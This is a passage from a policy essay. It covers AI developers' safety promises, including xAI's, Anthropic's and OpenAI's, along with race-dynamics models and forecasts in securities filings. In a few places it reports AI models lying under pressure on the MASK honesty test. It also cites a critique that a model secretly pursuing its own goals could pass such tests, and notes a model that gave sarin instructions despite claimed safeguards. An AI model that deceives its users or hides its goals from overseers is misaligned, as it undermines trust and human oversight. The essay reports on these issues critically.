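Companies also promised to follow their policies, which is harder to check than publication. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes two disputes from February 2026. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" in cyber capability, which appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test where the earlier model had scored 31.1%, but published no new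 risk evaluation, though its policy calls for one after a "material increase in performance". Google said the earlier evaluation applied and it had done further tests privately. Both companies may have been right, but nobody had the authority to decide.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a document that set itself another one. In its draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That meant May. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)".

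The sample numbers show why the blanks might have been hard to fill. For a test of practical virology, the sample limit was 15%, but the best language models already scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. For a set of professional hacking challenges, the limit was 30%, and the leading model had reached 35%. The draft doesn't make clear whether the limits applied to what a model could do before or after safeguards were added. If they applied before, xAI would have had to release models weaker than those already on the market, but if they applied after, a model could meet them by refusing to answer.

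xAI did not publish a new version in May. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". xAI published the finished policy on 20 August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul.

In that version, xAI (2025) replaced the long table of placeholders with two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. MASK asks a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one example from AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model has to promote a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has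 lied if it says yes but gives the right answer when asked neutrally.

The 50% limit on lying was the same as the sample number from February, so it had not become stricter in the extra six months. AI Lab Watch's more basic objection was that the test measures whether a model will lie to please whoever gives it instructions. A model secretly pursuing its own goals could behave honestly in such a test and still be dangerous.

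A week after publishing the policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The sentence that sets the limit has no such exception, and a coding agent can do more damage by deceiving its user than a chatbot that makes up facts. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That is close enough to the limit to raise the concern that xAI was aiming for it, though a single result could easily be a coincidence.

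xAI (2025) dated the next version of its policy 30 December 2025 and wrote that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect two days later. So xAI missed its own deadline by three months, then had a revised policy ready just before a legal one. This is only one company, but it fits the idea that developers are more likely to meet a deadline when missing it has consequences.

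### Anthropic's next safety level

Anthropic tied its promise to a condition instead of a date. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, set thresholds for dangerous abilities well beyond what the company's models could do at the time. One was the ability to substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected a model with that ability to need a set of safeguards called ASL-4, but left the details for "a future update". It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as early as it could, and always before it trained or released a model that crossed that threshold.

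Anthropic's promise to describe safeguards before training contained no date, which seems sensible for a technology that nobody can schedule. However, the promise still depended on a capability forecast. A company finds out what a model can do mostly by testing it, and by then much of the training is over. Anthropic would therefore need to forecast an ability before the model had it.

Anthropic partly addressed this problem by naming an earlier sign to watch for. Before its models could automate AI research, they would presumably be able to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time they could do those tasks, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update, and begin testing for the full threshold. This gives staff something measurable to prepare for while there is still time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections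 the same month.

Anthropic had not published a description of ASL-4 by February 2026, when it replaced the old system in version 3.0, the next version in METR's list. It broke its promise about ASL-4 only if one of its models crossed a threshold before then. Anthropic itself decided whether that had happened, so outsiders could see that the description was missing but could not tell whether it was overdue.

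Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account is direct evidence that condition-based promises, like dated ones, create pressure to reach a convenient conclusion. A company facing a deadline is tempted to call unfinished work finished, while one bound by a condition is tempted to decide that the condition hasn't arisen yet, especially when the safeguards are expensive and the model is ready to sell.

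### Which promises companies kept

A promise might be easier to keep, or harder to break quietly, if it names one deliverable and a fixed date, and if outsiders track who delivers. Splitting the four cases into separate promises gives some evidence on this.

| Promise | Clear deliverable | When due | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve superintelligence alignment | No | July 2027 | The research community's judgment | Not yet due; team disbanded |
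| OpenAI: spend 20% of computing power on it | No agreed measure | Over four years | Leaks only | Far below 20% for the team in its first ten months |
| Seoul: publish a safety policy | Yes | February 2025 | Two public trackers | 12 of 20 by March 2025 |
| xAI: publish an updated policy | Yes | May 2025 | Public trackers and critics | Three months late |
| xAI: stay under 50% on MASK | Yes | At each release | Published scores | Exceeded within a week; xAI says the limit didn't apply |
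| Anthropic: describe ASL-4 safeguards | Yes | Before a model needs them | The text, but not the condition | Undone when Anthropic replaced the policy |

The Seoul promise had all three features, and it probably caused some companies to write policies. The number of policies went from three to twelve in less than a year, and every one came from a company that had signed. The companies most willing to write a policy may also have been the most willing to sign, so the increase alone doesn't prove much. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not published detailed policies before Seoul, and all three had published them by the month after the deadline.

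The other explanation is how much each promise required of the company. A few people can write a safety policy in a few months, and a carefully worded one commits the company to very little. OpenAI's computing pledge would have taken chips away from products and other research. Its vagueness made it easier to break, but OpenAI might have broken a precise version too, just more visibly. None of these companies made a demanding promise with a clear deliverable, a date and a regular outside count, so these cases don't show whether those features would be enough to get such a promise kept.

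Outside counts also give companies credit for what is easy to count, such as whether they published a document. METR included xAI's draft in its total of twelve, though the draft was full of placeholders. xAI met the date with a thin document, as Lab X was tempted to do. The Midas Project is stricter and checks each part of the promise, which makes it harder for a company to get credit for a thin document. But this approach requires more judgment and gives companies more to dispute.

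### What a missed promise is worth

A public promise can be useful even when a company misses it, as OpenAI's computing pledge suggests. Without the 20% figure, Leike's complaint would have sounded like any manager asking for more resources. The figure let outsiders see that OpenAI had given the work much less priority than it had advertised, and they could take that into account when reading its promises in Seoul.

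xAI's policy was useful in a similar way. Its critics could compare a published limit with a published score within days. AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin after xAI had claimed to have safeguards against this. A week later it didn't. The criticism may not have caused the fix, but without the claim there would have been less to test.

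But this information is much less useful if companies respond by promising less, and there are signs that they have. xAI dropped most of its draft limits, and in July Axios reported a wider trend in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted two years earlier that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors won't keep funding enormous training runs at a company whose safety rules get in the way of returns.

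It's less clear that the misses taught companies this lesson. None seems to have led to a fine or delayed a product, so the companies suffered little beyond embarrassment. Anthropic did weaken its policy, but not after a public miss. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", which is a concern about keeping promises rather than missing them. Anthropic's promises are now less firm, but its 2026 roadmap has more dates than its old policy did.

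Legal penalties may discourage firm promises more than embarrassment does. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of fines by writing less. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document and left its detailed promises in its voluntary policy, which the law didn't cover. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

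But legal deadlines have also produced longer policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller policies as American and European deadlines approached. The institute still thought the policies had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The deadlines seem to have done more to get companies to write policies than to get them to make demanding commitments.

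Gallagher thinks someone other than the companies should write the minimum standards, much as an independent board writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that the technology is changing too fast for officials to know what the best standards would be. A smaller step would be to hold the Seoul signatories to their promise to explain publicly any change in their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that some had since weakened their policies without a clear justification.

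## GPT-4's quiet launch and whether announcements make rivals race

Anthropic cited its competitors' speed when it weakened its safety policy. Published forecasts could undermine the safety work they are meant to encourage if they make competitors move even faster. OpenAI looked into a version of this problem before it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold, would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter communications strategy than the one OpenAI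 had used for GPT-3.

OpenAI published only the direction of these effects, so readers can't tell whether the delay would have slowed rivals by a week or a year. It also didn't list the indicators the forecasters were predicting, so outsiders can't score the forecasts. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk, but it doesn't say whether it took the forecasters' advice.

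OpenAI was at least quiet about its methods at the launch, withholding technical details from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* and citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. But the report also says that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. A company deciding whether to pay for a huge training run might have found that more encouraging than any publicity.

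OpenAI also warned, based on recent launches, that a quiet strategy may do little to keep rivals from speeding up when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT, released less than four months earlier, fits the description. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's international effects would most likely come from greater demand for competing products in other countries. If so, rivals speed up mainly because customers want what they have seen, and a quiet announcement won't prevent that.

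However, the forecasters were judging the launch of a finished product. When a company predicts what its models will do in two years, customers have nothing to try, so the prediction can affect rivals only through what they learn from it. Several researchers have modelled how such knowledge affects a race.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that affects everyone.

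A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety level s. If the other team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the other team. To overtake, the other team must cut its own safety to just below s − D, so overtaking is worth almost s − D. It will overtake if

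s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e, capped at 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the other team's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it stays behind or catches up. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the other team would expect 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can choose a safety level of 0.8, and one with a lead of 0.5 or more can take every precaution.

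If the lead stays at 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 also raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. So an announcement could make the race safer without changing anyone's position, by persuading a rival that the leader's success wouldn't be so bad.

### What the teams know about each other

Suppose two teams each know their own capability but not their rival's, and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither team would gain by changing its choice, each team sets its safety level at c/(1 + e), where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. Stronger teams take more precautions because they will probably win anyway. With enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, however strong its rival is.

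The table compares that choice with what the same team does when both capabilities are public.

| Rival's capability | Leader's safety if each team knows only its own capability | Leader's safety if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

In this example, publishing capabilities makes the race safer if the rival is less than two-thirds as capable as the leader, and more dangerous if the rival is closer than that. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

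But disaster can also be more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 33% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Private knowledge is safer here because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. With public knowledge, two strong teams will both cut their precautions if they learn that they are evenly matched.

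The safest case is one in which teams don't know their own capability. With either set of numbers, both teams then choose total safety. Each has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions would improve a team's odds slightly, but not enough to justify the added danger in the half of cases it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is a poor description of companies that can now predict a model's loss before they train it.

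### When a small lead is decisive

The team with the best score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number, m, that they call decisiveness. If a team's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−md)).

When m is 0, two teams are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. If one of two equally capable teams gives up 0.2 of its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 1, 73% when m is 5, and 88% when m is 10. When m is extremely large, the team with the best score is certain to win, as in the earlier model.

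Public knowledge turns out to be safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In one set of simulations with strong enmity, the two were equally safe when decisiveness (m) was about 6. At that value, giving up 0.2 of safety raises a team's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 77%. At lower values, a team that learns its rival is close still gains little by cutting corners. This suggests that the danger of openness depends on how reliably skipping precautions helps a developer win. Nobody has a good estimate of this for AI. Skipping a month of tests might bring a release forward by a month, which matters little if rivals catch up with their next model but could matter a great deal if the first company to automate AI research then keeps widening its lead.

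Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The researchers think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

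But discovering the mistake didn't stop the race it may have started. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it had been wrong.

Sputnik, the first satellite, is an example of accurate information speeding up a rival. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then raised the programme's priority, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. Both cases were famous races with many causes, so they show how the mechanisms might work more than how often they do.

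### Whether a forecast is this kind of information

In the models, the information teams have about capabilities when they choose their precautions is always true, and nobody decides whether to reveal it. A developer chooses whether to publish a capability forecast, and the forecast may be wrong or exaggerated, so Khrushchev's boast is arguably a closer comparison than the public-information case.

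Rivals also have time to respond to a forecast. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that capabilities are fixed, because they expect races to be too short for states to increase their budgets much. But if Lab X says in 2026 what it will achieve in 2028, a rival can raise money, hire staff and order chips. The models leave out this response, which critics of forward guidance fear most.

Announcements could also discourage rivals from racing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a 2016 paper on research races, cites earlier work suggesting that companies might reveal their progress to show their commitment to the race or to persuade cautious competitors to leave it. A small AI company that reads about a leader's plans might sensibly build products on the leader's models instead of racing. The few companies near the front seem much less likely to do this, because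 they have already spent so much to stay there.

Rivals can also learn from a forecast that a technology is possible. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States increased its spending enormously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of two countries, that certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in a wider range of situations.

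This is a reason to publish probabilities instead of confident dates. A forecast such as "We think there is a 40% chance of this by 2028" gives governments the information they need for planning and gives rivals less reason to think that success is certain. However, one company's forecast probably won't change beliefs much, because most leaders in the industry already expect very capable AI soon.

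Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could increase risk if it wasn't well founded. They gave the example of excitement about language models when, according to them, experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress has since been much faster than those experts expected. The warning is still reasonable, but people may not know until years later which forecasts were hype.

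In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes openness about scientific methods and code, safety techniques, goals, and "capabilities and expectations for future progress". He thinks openness about expectations, which includes publishing forecasts, has mixed effects. It would help governments and society prepare, and might lead to more safety research where the risks are greatest, but in some models it could make the race worse.

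He worries mainly about sharing methods and code. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to make it controllable. With a large lead it can take the six months, but in a close race a less careful developer would overtake it. A forecast that reveals no methods doesn't narrow the gap like this, although readers may be able to infer from it which approach is working.

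Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally favours openness about goals, because rivals who expect to benefit from a developer's success have less reason to race. In the two-team model, this means lower enmity. A published safety milestone could also lower enmity if rivals believed it, but a capability forecast alone doesn't give them that reassurance.

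Companies tend to do the opposite of what Bostrom recommends. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose about their models, found that they share less about risks than about capabilities, scoring only 32% on risks. The index covers existing models, but OpenAI also shared less about risks than about capabilities in its two dated goals.

### Overestimated rivals and conditional promises

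When companies keep their progress secret, their rivals still form beliefs about it, and without good information they may assume the worst. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

AI companies have a similar problem, because they may use their best models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals observe a company's internal capabilities only after a lag. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that face such a high risk of disaster that each would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. When they can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will give up first. In that situation,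 better information about rivals would make stopping easier.

In an appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes three safety commitments that apply only if it knows enough about its competitors. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
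| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed its competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

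Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the most worrying case, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. They also don't apply when Anthropic lacks the information to tell, which it admits will often happen. The company can still choose to pause in these situations, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

A competitor's forecast could therefore release Anthropic from a promise. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Anthropic built a highly capable model in 2027, it would struggle to find "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have one, even if OpenAI was privately far behind. An overoptimistic target could do harm in this way even if it didn't make anyone work faster. A competitor that published convincing evidence of its own safeguards would make Anthropic's second promise more likely to apply.

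Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Its next Risk Report must then describe what it knows about competitors' current and future capabilities and safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if this argument plays a major role in the decision. They can judge the argument much better if competitors have published honest forecasts.

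OpenAI's Charter contains an older promise that depends on a forecast. In a passage quoted in the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The other project is in the best position to estimate that chance. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast put powerful AI within two years, but it was about AI in general, not whether Anthropic would get there first.

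The two-team model supports Anthropic's argument against promising to pause alone less than one might expect. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader publicly binds itself to total safety, the other team can win with a safety level of almost 0.8. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%.

This happens because the second team fears disaster as much as the leader does and cuts only the precautions it must. If the second team were reckless, or wrongly sure that its AI was safe, the leader's promise could make things worse. A third team close behind the second would remove most of the benefit, because those two would race each other. To judge whether to pause alone, a developer would need to know how far behind its rivals are, how close they are to one another, and their attitudes to risk.

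### How people and companies have responded

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

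The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In the fullest version of the analysis, which covered 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though this result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

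Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the results need to be replicated. The players also saw what their rivals had done, whereas rivals reading a forecast learn only what might happen. Still, if companies behave like the players, an announcement that makes a rival feel behind is risky, and visible evidence that a developer is taking precautions could help.

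There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that a published goal changed another company's plans. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is not a very good test. Seven months before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. If Anthropic believed its own forecast, it would have had little reason to speed up in response to OpenAI's later date.

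Information about rivals also spreads without official announcements, so a published forecast may add little to what companies already know about each other. If Tristan Buckmaster's disputed account of the Navier–Stokes proof is right, a competitor can redirect its research after hearing about a promising approach, even when no one has announced a goal publicly.

In one clearer case of a company responding to a competitor's news, the response improved safety. OpenAI's security incident in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, where it found three incidents. Anthropic was responding to an incident rather than a published goal, but the case shows that disclosure can prompt a competitor to check its own safety as well as to hurry.

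It will be hard to learn much by comparing open companies with secretive ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy. If so, the companies that publish least may be the ones racing hardest, which would make openness look safer than it is.

Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that it was delaying its next frontier model may be a better test, because competitors learned something specific that they probably didn't all know, and early enough to act on it. If one of them brings a training run forward and its staff cite Anthropic's delay, that would support the critics. A competitor announcing a similar delay would support the idea that companies find it easier to slow down when they know others are doing so.

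## Scaling plans and the law on statements to investors

Developers publish more about their future computing power than about their future models or safety work, because they can't build data centres alone. Investors want to know what they are paying for, chip makers need early orders, and a power company can take years to provide a grid connection. No supplier needs to know when a developer will finish an alignment test. Some of these partners are listed companies that must tell their own shareholders about large contracts, so outsiders can sometimes compare two accounts of the same deal.

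Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. To sell them, the company had to publish a prospectus, and a misleading statement in a prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars. The listing therefore gives some evidence on whether liability improves a developer's guidance.

### What OpenAI's $1.4 trillion counted

In October 2025, OpenAI announced its goal of an automated researcher and outlined a long-term plan for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* gives the projected "total cost of ownership" as about $1.4 trillion, which works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. Total cost of ownership normally includes the cost of running equipment as well as buying it, so the figure was neither a construction budget nor money OpenAI had raised.

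Altman also described a much larger ambition, an "AI factory" that could add one gigawatt a week. At that rate, OpenAI would add the 30 gigawatts in about seven months, and at the same cost per gigawatt, a year of building would cost about $2.4 trillion. Someone planning a power grid would need to know whether OpenAI was preparing for 30 gigawatts in total or one gigawatt a week.

The 30 gigawatts would also power far more than the automated researcher. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts, 30 gigawatts would run 15 million chips. A researcher that used 300,000 chips would use 2% of them. In the plan, OpenAI doesn't say how it would divide the rest between training new models and serving customers.

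Altman said OpenAI would expand as its confidence in its models and its revenue grew. He also thought big scientific discoveries were possible by 2028 if the plan held. The capability forecast therefore depended on the scaling plan, which itself depended partly on the forecast, so the two aren't independent evidence that powerful AI is coming.

### One company, five totals

Anthropic's computing plans are contracts, which makes them firmer than OpenAI's outline. Much of the money is due however little customers use its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The total still depends on what the reader counts. The first four figures below come from two articles about Anthropic's October filing, Kahn's and 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). The last comes from an amendment a week later, described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating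 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least $389.9 billion | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts with all its major partners |
| Over $530 billion | Computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus deals to lease chips |
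| About $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Anthropic wrote that "substantially all" of the last total was for computing and infrastructure. The payments are spread over about two decades. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's $1.4 trillion, because it is a sum of signed contracts, while OpenAI's figure is the projected cost of owning and running equipment it hoped to have.

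### What a computing plan says about capability

A scaling plan can help forecast a model's loss even if it isn't very accurate. In the invented example used earlier for GPT-4's scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the reducible part of the loss by 15%, so doubling the computing power would cut that part by only about 5%. A plan that was wrong by a factor of two would therefore barely change the forecast, as long as the developer used the same share of its chips for training.

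Outsiders usually don't know that share or how efficiently the developer will use its chips. Anthropic's page for investors lists a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among its third-quarter highlights. Plans also change at short notice. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones. It presumably needed more computing than it had arranged in advance.

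The contracts suggest that Anthropic expects enormous growth, since signing them would not have been sensible otherwise. It earned $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to bring in the $895.4 billion they require. As of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

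But Anthropic could get that growth by selling models only somewhat better than today's to many more businesses, so the contracts are much weaker evidence that it expects AI to automate research by a particular date. They also give it a motive to sound optimistic. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, who warned that the commitments would consume vast amounts of cash and that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on companies that compete with it.

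### What Anthropic told investors about automated research

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 26 October. A registration statement contains the prospectus that a company gives to buyers. Anthropic amended the statement three times before the SEC declared it effective on 18 November. These amendments are more informative than the first version.

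Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared Anthropic's statements about AI speeding up its own research. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

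On 10 November, Anthropic removed the line about current models and announced that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". It based this conclusion on a forecast and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of existing models. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects.

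This was probably the most important safety forecast Anthropic made in 2026, but Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A government official who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could easily have missed it. The forecast also changes how the company's safety dates look, such as the date for the "eyes on everything" record, which isn't due until January 2027.

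Outsiders can't examine the forecast. Anthropic didn't give a date, say how much acceleration it expected or specify which future models it meant. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions because some of the information could help other developers move faster.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the prospectus also states that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering changing its scaling policy to keep people in charge of development. It also warned that its models might improve faster than it could develop and test safety measures.

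Investors need to know whether Anthropic would accept slower progress in that situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan, since Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

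Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next frontier model. An investor relying on Mowshowitz's reading would have expected a smaller cost, although six weeks is short compared with contracts that last for years.

### When a forecast can be fraud

Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942, is the main US rule against securities fraud. It prohibits false statements of important facts and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers private companies too, so OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to it when they raised money from private investors. An investor who sues must show that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly, that the investor relied on the statement, and that the statement caused a loss.

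Whether a wrong forecast was fraudulent depends on what the speaker believed and knew at the time. If Altman had privately thought an automated researcher by March 2028 was impossible, announcing the goal in order to sell shares could have been fraud. If he thought it was possible but doubtful, his warning that OpenAI "may totally fail" would help his defense a great deal.

Courts also dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which American lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them. Specific forecasts, which are the most useful to the public, are therefore the riskiest for the company. A chief executive can safely tell investors that AI will transform science, but investors could sue over a claim that a model will complete half of all two-day research tasks by June.

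Congress tried to reduce this problem in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The law created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which private investors can't win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement. These statements include revenue projections, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, even if the investor can prove recklessness.

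Most courts treat these protections as alternatives, so a company with good enough warnings may be safe without anyone examining what its executives believed. But the safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present, such as "our agents already do most of our research". It also doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

### Why the safe harbour leaves out a company's first sale of shares

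Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour. Buyers in these offerings know much less than the sellers, and the company has no public record of forecasts that they can check. The law also makes it unusually easy for these buyers to sue. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they have to prove only that the registration statement contained an important false statement or misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or, in most cases, that they read the registration statement.

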